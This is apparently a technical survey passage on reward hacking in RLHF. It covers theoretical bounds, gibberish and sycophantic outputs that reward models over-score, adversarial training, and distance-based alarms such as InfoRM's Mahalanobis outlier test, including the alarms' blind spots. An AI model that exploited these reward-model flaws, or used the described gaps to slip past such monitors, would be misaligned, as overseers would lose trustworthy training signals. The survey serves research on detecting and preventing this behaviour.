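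## Whether outputs that a reward model over-scores lie far from its training data

The first premise is that over-scored outputs lie outside the data on which a reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues originally proposed this to explain overoptimization, but did not test it. Later evidence is mixed. Optimization can do only limited harm while a policy stays close to its starting point, and some of the worst exploits look nothing like training data. But reward models also over-score fluent, ordinary-looking answers, partly because of patterns in the training data.

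### A guarantee for policies that stay close

People usually choose a proxy reward because it tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this to define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive on the outputs of the starting policy $\pi_0$. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under $\pi_0$.

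To say how far the optimized policy $\pi$ has moved, they use the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and chi-squared with the ratio itself, so chi-squared reacts much more strongly to outputs that the starting policy hardly ever wrote. Their theorem is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

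where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under $\pi_0$. It applies to any policy $\pi$ that never writes something $\pi_0$ could not.

The proof is short. Let $P$ and $T$ be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under $\pi_0$. The difference $e = P - rT$ also has mean 0 under $\pi_0$, and its variance there is $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. With $w = \pi/\pi_0$, the average of $e$ under the new policy is

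$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)\,e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]} = \sqrt{\chi^2\,(1-r^2)},$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The left side is also the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain, and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and that optimization has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. Since $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$, the true gain is at least $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ at a divergence of $\chi^2 = 1$. At $\chi^2 = 4$ the lower bound is $(1-1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound reaches zero at $\chi^2 = 2.78$, so with this proxy gain, reward hacking is impossible at any smaller divergence. This bound is the best theoretical support for the first premise.

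The converse does not hold, because a policy can move a long way and still improve. Best-of-N sampling is an example. If no scores tie, its chi-squared divergence is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, which is 1.3 at N = 4 and 255 at N = 512. In the earlier example of ordinary error, quality and error had the same variance, so $r = 0.71$. At N = 4 the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.32, and the actual gain is 0.73. From N = 13 onwards it guarantees no gain, yet the true gain keeps growing and reaches 2.15 at N = 512.

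The theorem differs from the premise in two ways. First, it measures divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, which matches the reward model's training data only if annotators compared answers from a similar policy. Second, the divergence is computed from probabilities, while the alarm uses activations, so an answer can be very rare under $\pi_0$ and still have a representation close to the reference mean.

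Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalizing divergence from the starting policy during training. In their chatbot experiment, a more robust reward model stood in for the true reward. Its median score was 16.37 for the starting policy and fell to 9.16 after optimization without a penalty. With the best penalty weight, the median was 16.81 for KL divergence and 16.94 for chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the gains over the starting policy were modest, and the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

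### Extreme errors at almost no KL cost

KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, these policies get no more true reward than the starting policy.

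The construction raises the probability of scores above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, however large $t$ is. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{score} > t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, suppose that a score above $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ under the starting policy. The new policy could give an answer that scores above 1,000 once in a hundred times instead of once in a billion. This would raise the average score by at least $c = 10$, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15 nats. Giving an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 times would raise the average by just as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the first change would require a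 divergence of about 5,000 nats.

An operator who watched only the KL divergence would see almost no change. But the chi-squared divergence in the two cases is about 100,000 and 100 million, because the exploits are so much more common than under the starting policy, which would practically never write them. This is a reason not to rely on a KL average over the whole policy. Whether an alarm that examines each output could catch the exploits depends on whether their rarity shows up in the activations.

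Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy-tailed errors shows only what is possible, since the reward models they examined did not look heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a language model with one of them. The scores of the written texts were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also extended Gao and colleagues' result about independent, normally distributed errors to light-tailed errors in general. The measured decline in quality therefore suggests that errors and quality are not independent, though Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails in the reward models where it was measured could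 also explain it.

Even a large sample of ordinary outputs provides little evidence about the extremes that strong optimization can reach. The study's own search was limited, and more recent searches have found much larger errors in other reward models.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for meaningless text that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They compared the resulting text with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts and, as a control, with sequences of random tokens.

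| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimized gibberish, first setting | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimized gibberish, second setting | +43.78 | +14.81 |

In the second setting, the Llama-based reward model scored each of the 800 pieces of gibberish higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. This is the kind of failure that the first premise describes, because any reader would recognize the text as worthless and it resembles nothing that annotators would have compared.

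The random tokens are just as meaningless, yet the reward model gave them very low scores, so an output can be far from the training data without being over-scored. The reward model extrapolates wrongly in particular places, and optimization finds them. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a score is inflated. This is consistent with the premise, which only requires over-scored outputs to be far away. An operator could look for outputs that are both distant and high-scoring, since an optimizer gains nothing from low-scoring ones.

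Zhang and colleagues did not test a distance detector or any other defence on the gibberish. The gibberish would probably have an unusually large distance, but how large is unknown. A reward model's score is normally a weighted sum of the last token's activations, so an output whose score is $k$ standard deviations above the reference average must have a Mahalanobis distance of at least $k$. But a shift of a few standard deviations in a single direction is easily hidden by ordinary variation across thousands of activations.

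If the high score were the only unusual thing about the gibberish, a simple cap on the score would be a better alarm. A cap might work on the Llama-based model, where GPT-5's answers to two of the prompts scored 28.75 and 30.63, but it would not work on the Qwen-based model, where one GPT-5 answer scored 18.50, above the average for gibberish in either setting.

### Disagreement between reward models

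Another way to detect unfamiliar outputs is to score them with several reward models trained on the same preferences. The models give similar scores where the training data are plentiful but may extrapolate differently elsewhere. A wide spread in their scores is therefore a sign that an output is out-of-distribution, and this method doesn't require measuring distances between activations.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a method called Adv-RM on this idea in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. They kept an answer if the disagreement between the two models' scores was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. The method worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. In 79% to 100% of the cases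 that people judged, the answer that the target model scored higher was the worse one.

The weaknesses varied by model: one gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. A detector that averages over tokens could miss nonsense in the middle of a long answer. An answer that repeats the prompt may not look distant at all, because it consists entirely of ordinary text.

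Bukharin and colleagues also checked how well disagreement predicts quality, as judged by a larger reward model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement was practically useless, and −0.70 on the adversarial answers. Some of that strong correlation comes from the search itself, which looked for answers that the second reward model scored low, and that model had learned from the same judge's labels. Still, the contrast suggests that disagreement is informative when it is extreme and mostly noise otherwise. Penalizing disagreement during training would therefore disturb the reward for ordinary answers without making it more accurate.

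They used the adversarial answers as training data rather than to build an alarm. Each one became the rejected answer in a new pair, with an ordinary answer preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search for adversarial answers no longer succeeded. Reinforcement learning against the new reward model kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as before. The main benefit was stability, since the RewardBench score rose only from 83.29 to 83.99 and the best quality reached in the setup with a known judge was only slightly higher. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse.

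These gains came from adding a few over-scored outputs to the training data, which is evidence that some such outputs lie outside it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any error that all the reward models share. Reward models are likely to share errors that come from the preference data.

### Over-scored text that looks ordinary

Some shared errors involve features that are common in good answers. Reward models tend to favour long answers regardless of how helpful they are, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs to the list of known biases.

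*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five reward model biases using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

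They then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The training data therefore contain many answers with these features, and the reward models seem to have learned a strong preference from a weak statistical tendency.

Nobody has checked how these answers would score on a distance alarm. Heavy jargon might trigger the alarm at the lower layers, where rare words appear far from the training data, but a vague answer full of common words would probably appear especially close to it. If a reward model over-scores vague answers, the alarm would then miss them.

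Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models preferred flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so the models did not overrate flattery by the standard of human preference. But people can prefer an answer that misleads them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, they used a model to generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

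They also derived how much optimization changes the frequency of any behaviour. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not, let $s(y)$ be its score, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the KL penalty. At the ideal end point of training,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\; e^{s/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\big[e^{s/\lambda}\big]}.$$

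The right-hand side depends only on answers the starting policy already writes and on their scores. If agreement tends to go with high scores among those answers, it becomes more common even if the optimizer produces no new kinds of answers.

Suppose that 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with the false belief, that agreement adds exactly one point to the score, and that $\lambda = 0.5$. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 76%. This is a clear change in the policy, with a chi-squared divergence of about 1.0, though the divergence would be only 2.3 even if every answer agreed. But the agreeing answers are the same ones as before and look no more unusual than they did then, so an alarm that examines answers one at a time would have nothing to detect.

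Shapira and colleagues trace the bias towards agreement to the annotators. In their model, if people favour agreement strongly enough when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, a reward model that fits those preferences perfectly will also score agreement higher. More data of the same kind would not help, because the reward model already fits the preferences. Distance from the training data can reveal where a reward model is extrapolating, but this bias comes from the training data themselves.

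An output's similarity to the training data can even raise its score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes correlations between reward and how typical an answer is of a particular family of language models, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Answers by these models are common in widely used preference data, and reward models may have learned to favour their style. An answer that exploited this bias would become more typical of the training data as its score rose.

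Of these studies, only *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) directly measured distance from the reward model's training data. The researchers trained three policies with different degrees of caution, then optimized each against a group of reward models on school mathematics problems. They used the cosine distance between an answer's representation in one reward model and the average representation of that model's training data. The most cautious policy was the closest to the data but showed the most reward hacking, with a cumulative damage score of 146, against 43 and 31 for the other two.

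This is the opposite of what the premise predicts, but the evidence is weak. With three policies, a perfect ordering in a given direction happens by chance one time in six. The measure of damage is also unstable, since the gap used to calculate it reached negative millions for one policy. The paper also describes the cautious policy's answers as close to the training data in some places and far from it in others.

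### Both kinds of error in the same reward model

A single reward model can have some exploits that lie far from its training data and others that look ordinary. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot against the same Llama-based Skywork model that gave gibberish such high scores. They used a KL penalty and added a length penalty to stop the chatbot from writing ever longer answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels. Blocking one exploit had therefore pushed the chatbot towards another that is harder to see, because a short, confident, wrong answer looks much like a short, confident, correct one.

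Which kind of error dominates probably depends on the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues reached such strange text because they used no KL penalty and searched beyond natural language. Best-of-N, or reinforcement learning with a strong penalty, mostly chooses among answers that the starting policy might have written anyway, so biases from the preference data matter more there. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides broader evidence that over-scored outputs lie far from the training data, reporting that hacked answers were outliers in the latent space of its reward model, InfoRM, on all 15 datasets tested. But this is not true of all over-scored outputs, and nobody knows what share it covers.

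All four combinations of distance and over-scoring are possible. The experiments behind these examples did not compute a distance score, so the rows of the table are based on how the text looks.

| | Over-scored | Not over-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | A fluent answer that agrees with the user's false belief. A distance alarm misses it. | A clear, correct answer to a common question. The alarm rightly lets it pass. |
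| Far from the training data | Optimized gibberish, with an average score of up to +43.78. The alarm has a chance of catching it. | Random tokens, with an average score of −3.42. The alarm flags them, but an optimizer would not have chosen them. |

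## Outliers in the latent space of an information-bottleneck reward model

Most experiments on over-scored outputs have not measured how far those outputs lie from ordinary ones. The main exception is work on InfoRM, a reward model designed to resist reward hacking. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues noticed that hacked outputs appeared as outliers among the model's internal representations. Their longer follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), turned this into an alarm based on Mahalanobis distance, and then into a training penalty. This is the most direct test of a distance alarm so far, because the researchers compared outliers in real reinforcement-learning runs with labels of hacking, but the alarm seems to work only in an unusual kind of reward model.

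### Training a reward model through a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model computes its score from a vector of thousands of activations, many of which describe features of the text that don't affect whether people prefer it. InfoRM adds a much narrower layer before the score, typically with 128 coordinates, and is trained with a penalty on the information that passes through this layer. Miao and colleagues intended this *information bottleneck* to keep the features that predict preferences and discard the rest.

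They express the goal in terms of mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $X$ be a pair of answers, $S$ their representation in the narrow layer, and $Y$ the annotators' choice between them. Ideally, training would maximize

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

Here $I(S;Y)$ is the information the representation carries about the choice, $I(X;S\mid Y)$ is the further information it carries about the answers, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on that further information.

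Neither quantity is practical to compute, so training optimizes a bound instead. For each answer, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\tau_j$ for every coordinate $j$. It then draws the coordinate at random, as $s_j = \mu_j + \tau_j\epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. A small network called the decoder converts the vector $s$ into a score $r(s)$. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ represent the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for the pair is

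$$-\log\sigma\big(r(s_c)-r(s_r)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{both answers}}\;\sum_j \tfrac12\big(\mu_j^2+\tau_j^2-1-\log \tau_j^2\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and lowering it raises a lower bound on $I(S;Y)$. The second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the encoder's output from a standard normal distribution. On average, this divergence is at least $I(X;S)$, which is at least $I(X;S\mid Y)$.

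The bottleneck penalty on a coordinate is zero if the coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer, because it is then pure noise. Suppose instead that its standard deviation is 0.5 and its mean is +2 for one answer in a pair and −2 for the other. The penalty is then 2.32 nats per answer, which adds 0.46 to the loss for the pair at $\beta = 0.1$. If the coordinate tracks what annotators prefer, using it as the score cuts the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.69 to about 0.02, which more than offsets the penalty. If it is unrelated to their choices, nothing offsets the penalty, and training pushes the coordinate back towards noise.

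The bottleneck therefore discards information based on whether it predicts the annotators' choices, not whether it matters. For example, it may well keep list formatting, which Bharadwaj and colleagues found to correlate with annotators' choices. A later paper, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, targets such features explicitly by training the reward model to carry as little information as possible about length, sycophancy or format.

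InfoRM improved on a standard reward model in a simulation by Miao and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. When they optimized a policy against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell late in training, but with InfoRM it kept rising, even when they flipped 25% of the preference labels. Policies trained against InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, so the bottleneck seems to have removed some of the length bias.

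The narrow layer can also make a distance alarm more accurate. The five-standard-deviation shift that gave an AUROC of only 0.58 among 4,096 activations would give about 0.84 among 128 coordinates, provided the compression preserves the shift.

### From clusters to a share of outliers

The 2024 paper's alarm was the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). To compute it, Miao and colleagues group the trained policy's outputs into clusters in InfoRM's latent space, meaning the space of its 128-coordinate representations. For each cluster $C_i$, they measure the Euclidean distance $d_i$ from its centre to the nearest output of the starting model, then add up

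$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of outputs in the cluster. If 900 outputs form a cluster 0.2 away from the nearest ordinary output and 100 form another that is 6 away, the CSI is 180 + 600 = 780. In a run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared.

The CSI describes a whole batch, so it cannot flag a single output. The published pseudocode also appears to treat all points that fit no cluster as one cluster, so outliers on opposite sides could average to a centre among the ordinary outputs. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the latest change in CSI is more than ten times the average earlier change. A steady rise would never trigger this rule, and they do not report testing it. They also acknowledge that their monitoring lags behind the hacking because it requires generating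 and scoring a set of test outputs.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* replaces the CSI with a statistical test of each output:

1. Collect outputs from the model before reinforcement learning and compute the mean and covariance of their InfoRM representations.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ of each output from the trained policy.
3. Convert it to a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has coordinates would exceed $D^2$.
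4. Report the share of outputs with a p-value below 0.01.

The paper calls this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). With 128 coordinates, an output counts as an outlier if its squared distance exceeds about 168. If the reference outputs were exactly Gaussian and plentiful, an unchanged policy would have a MOP of 1%.

### The outliers during training

The 2025 experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data about helpful and harmless answers, then optimized the language models with reinforcement learning. They collected answers to prompts from 15 datasets, including general instructions, factual questions and requests for harmful content. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution,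 or strayed far from the question. In one hacked answer, the model explains what soil suits a cactus, wishes the reader happy gardening, and then gives unrequested advice on moving a succulent outdoors.

For all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers plotted the Mahalanobis distances of outputs from before training, normal outputs from after it, and hacked outputs. In every combination, they report, hacked outputs had much larger distances, while the trained policy's normal outputs stayed close to those of the starting model. When a policy was optimizing a standard reward model, its MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, but with InfoRM it remained low.

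For these kinds of hacking, this supports the second premise, that distance ranks bad outputs above acceptable ones. Normal outputs had also changed during reinforcement learning, so distance was not just detecting that the policy had been trained. Evidence for the first premise is less direct, because the reference set came from the starting model rather than the reward model's training data, and GPT-4 judged the answers without using their scores. A hacked label therefore means that an answer was bad, not necessarily that the reward model over-scored it.

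Many of the clearest outliers came from policies trained against a standard reward model, with InfoRM used only to measure the results. These outliers therefore don't show whether a policy trained with feedback from InfoRM could avoid detection.

Neither paper reports an AUROC, true-positive rate or false-positive rate for individual outputs. The share of outliers can't replace these figures. If 20% of a policy's outputs were outliers and GPT-4 labelled 20% as hacked, the two groups could be identical or have no outputs in common. The separation in the plots makes a large overlap likely, but it doesn't show how many acceptable outputs the alarm would flag.

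The researchers also tested early stopping on Llama2 with two sets of prompts. Training against the standard reward model and stopping when MOP signalled hacking produced a better policy than training to the end or training with a KL penalty. The researchers show the win rates only in a chart and do not say what outlier share triggered the stop. The result still suggests that the average over many outputs is useful for monitoring a run, even if nobody knows how well the distance classifies a single answer.

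### Where the method fails

The separation disappeared in a standard reward model, where the representations were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs. The researchers conclude that their alarm and penalty apply only to InfoRM's latent space. This is a serious limitation for distance alarms in general, because most reward models have no bottleneck.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. It is a comparison of t-SNE plots, which reduce the representations to two dimensions and preserve which points are neighbours but not how far apart the groups are. The comparison does not include Mahalanobis distances in the standard model, and these distances might separate the outputs better than the plots suggest.

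It is also unclear which part of InfoRM makes hacked outputs appear as outliers. The information penalty might help by removing distracting features, or having 128 coordinates instead of thousands might be enough. Miao and colleagues found that hacked outputs remained outliers at each of three latent sizes and three values of $\beta$, so the effect does not depend on precise choices of these settings. But they did not test a narrow layer without an information penalty, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

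An operator with a standard reward model could train InfoRM on the same preference data and use it only as a monitor, as the researchers did when they measured policies trained against the standard model. This requires training a second reward model and running every output to be checked through it.

The choice of distance mattered even with the bottleneck. On Llama2's answers to general instructions, the Euclidean distances of hacked and normal outputs overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all outputs. Only Mahalanobis distance separated hacked from normal outputs. This suggests that hacked outputs move in directions in which normal outputs barely vary. For example, if normal outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of ten directions and a hacked output moves by 0.5 in each, its Euclidean displacement is only 1.6, which larger variation in other directions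 can easily hide, but its squared Mahalanobis distance grows by 250.

Such an alarm therefore depends heavily on accurate estimates of small variances. With 1,000 reference outputs and 128 coordinates, estimation error alone would cause about 14% of ordinary outputs to exceed a threshold that only 1% should exceed in theory.

### Labels, filtering and an extra mapping

GPT-4's three criteria cover well-known symptoms of reward hacking, but these symptoms may be easier to detect than others. Severe repetition and irrelevant text probably change a representation a good deal. A fluent answer that agrees with the user's false belief meets none of the criteria, so it would count as normal in these experiments, and a small distance for it would look like a success in the plots.

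*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people agreed with GPT-4's hacking labels more than 95% of the time. This is reassuring about the labels for the listed faults, but it isn't evidence about faults outside the list. How reassuring it is also depends on how common hacking was among the checked answers. If only 5% were hacked, a labeller that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time.

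*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* assumes that the reference representations are Gaussian. A footnote explains that the researchers enforce this approximately by keeping only samples within a high-probability ellipsoid, which removes those with the largest Mahalanobis distances. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also removes some acceptable but unusual outputs, so new outputs of the same kind will look more abnormal than they should. If the filter removes 5% of acceptable outputs, for example, the alarm may flag a similar share of them in use, despite its nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The paper does not give a false-positive rate on unfiltered outputs.

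According to the other footnote, the researchers also apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the representations before computing distances, which makes hacked outputs easier to distinguish. They do not specify the mapping or how they fitted it. If they chose it after seeing the hacked outputs, part of the separation comes from that choice, and the alarm may work less well on a new kind of exploit. If they fitted it to the outputs from before and after training together, an output's distance would depend on which other outputs were in the batch. An alarm needs a mapping that is fixed before it is applied to the outputs being checked.

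Hacked outputs were also visible as outliers in the earlier t-SNE plots, and the effect appeared in four language models, so these problems do not make the pattern an artefact. But the reported p-values are not reliable error rates, and someone who implements the published formula without the extra steps may get weaker separation.

### Subtracting the distance from the reward

The researchers also used the distance to prevent hacking instead of only detecting it. Their method, information-bottleneck latent regularization (IBL), trains the policy on

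$$r(x) - \gamma D(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is InfoRM's score for the output $x$, $D(x)$ is its Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra computation is small, because InfoRM produces the representation anyway when it scores the output.

They justify the penalty as a form of pessimism about the reward model. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, and that the reward model has estimated the weights from preference data. The data determine the weights well in directions where the answers vary a lot and poorly where they vary little. Measuring rewards relative to the average reference output, this gives

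$$r(x) - r^*(x) \le \sqrt{B}\, D(x),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $B$ is a constant that limits the total error in the weights. The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Subtracting $\sqrt{B}\,D(x)$ from the score gives the lowest reward that is consistent with the data.

This nearly proves the first premise, since it implies that an output with a small distance cannot be badly over-scored. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The derivation assumes that the decoder is a weighted sum, while InfoRM's is a neural network. It also assumes that the preference data came from the starting model, but in these experiments the data came from Anthropic and the starting models had learned from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Finally, it assumes that annotators' choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If annotators systematically prefer flattery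 or agreement, the estimated weights will be wrong even in directions with plenty of data, and the bound fails.

The paper describes IBL as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, but the proof lets the worst-case weights differ between outputs, whereas a single pessimistic reward model would use the same weights for all of them. The penalized objective is therefore a lower bound on the pessimistic one and may be more conservative than necessary.

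To test the penalty, the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare answers from different policies, showing it each pair in both orders. The table gives the win and loss percentages for policies trained with InfoRM and IBL. The remaining comparisons were ties. "Harmless" refers to prompts from the harmlessness half of the Anthropic data.

| Model | Against InfoRM with no penalty, helpful | Against InfoRM with no penalty, harmless | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, helpful | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, harmless |
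|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 | 57.0 to 13.0 | 30.0 to 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 to 20.8 | 43.6 to 17.9 | 62.4 to 16.8 | 32.0 to 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 to 19.4 | 42.0 to 20.3 | 50.7 to 15.9 | 33.3 to 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 to 28.1 | 34.8 to 19.6 | 51.2 to 17.0 | 31.6 to 27.5 |

Compared with no penalty, IBL helped most on the harmless prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking late in training. The gain was small on the helpful prompts, where InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking. In another test, the researchers reduced the risk of hacking by using two helpful prompts for every harmless one. IBL's lead over no penalty was then only 2.3 percentage points on helpful prompts and 8.7 on harmless ones. These results are consistent with the penalty working mainly by suppressing hacked outputs.

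The comparison with the KL penalty shows the opposite pattern. The KL penalty did nearly as well as IBL on harmless prompts, so it too suppressed most of the hacking, but it did far worse on helpful prompts, probably because it also discouraged useful changes. In these experiments, distance thus worked better than KL divergence mostly because it let the policy improve more where hacking was not the main problem.

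### Evidence from outside the latent space

After training with IBL, policies had very few outliers, but the penalty directly discourages the distance that MOP measures, so this isn't independent evidence that they had stopped hacking. MOP would also fall if the policy had found exploits that InfoRM represents as ordinary. The same objection applies to the paper's comparison with several other reward models, including ensembles. Because of cost, the researchers judged hacking in that comparison only by the outliers in InfoRM's latent space, so it can't show whether the alarm is right.

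They reply to this objection that GPT-4 also labelled fewer outputs as hacked and preferred the answers from the penalized policies. Neither measure uses InfoRM's representations, so GPT-4 should still have detected repetitions and needless refusals if the policy had only learned to hide them from the distance measure. IBL also shortened the answers, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the win rates.

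In hyperparameter tests on Llama2, MOP indicated that hacking persisted when $\beta$ or $\gamma$ was below 0.1 and stopped at 0.1. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were also highest at 0.1 for both, so an operator using MOP alone would have chosen the same settings as one using the win rates.

The energy-loss experiments by Miao and colleagues are less circular. They penalized changes in a different quantity, the amount by which the policy's activations shrink in its final layer, and took the reward from a standard reward model. On Llama3, this reduced both the outputs that GPT-4 labelled as hacked and the outliers in InfoRM's latent space, although InfoRM was not used in the training. The outliers therefore became rarer when a separate cause reduced hacking. The comparison covers one penalty and comes from the same research group, but it is better evidence for the alarm than a low MOP after IBL.

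These checks would still miss an exploit that is not an outlier in InfoRM's latent space and that GPT-4 does not label as hacking. IBL shortens answers, and a length penalty that also shortened answers made Lamparth and colleagues' chatbot less accurate. GPT-4's criteria for hacking do not include factual errors. An evaluation with known correct answers would show whether IBL also reduces accuracy.

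## Marking down atypical answers when picking the best of many samples

InfoRM applies its distance penalty while a policy trains, but the same idea can also be used on a finished language model, when a best-of-N system picks among its answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) describe a method called *caution*, which lowers each answer's score by an amount proportional to how atypical its representation is. Caution removes most of the accuracy loss at large N on one benchmark and part of it on two others. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from catching reward hacking.

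### From a bonus for novelty to a penalty

The measure of atypicality is the prediction error of a network trained to copy another, an idea from research on exploration. A reinforcement-learning agent in a game with rare rewards may never find one by acting at random, so researchers give it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes this bonus with two neural networks. The *target* network has fixed random weights, and the *predictor* network learns to reproduce the target's output on situations the agent has already met. The predictor's error is the bonus. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

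Prediction error can be high for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Burda and colleagues list three: randomness in the quantity to predict, a predictor too limited to fit the target, and training that fails to find the best fit. Their design avoids the first two, because the target is a fixed function that the predictor could in principle match exactly.

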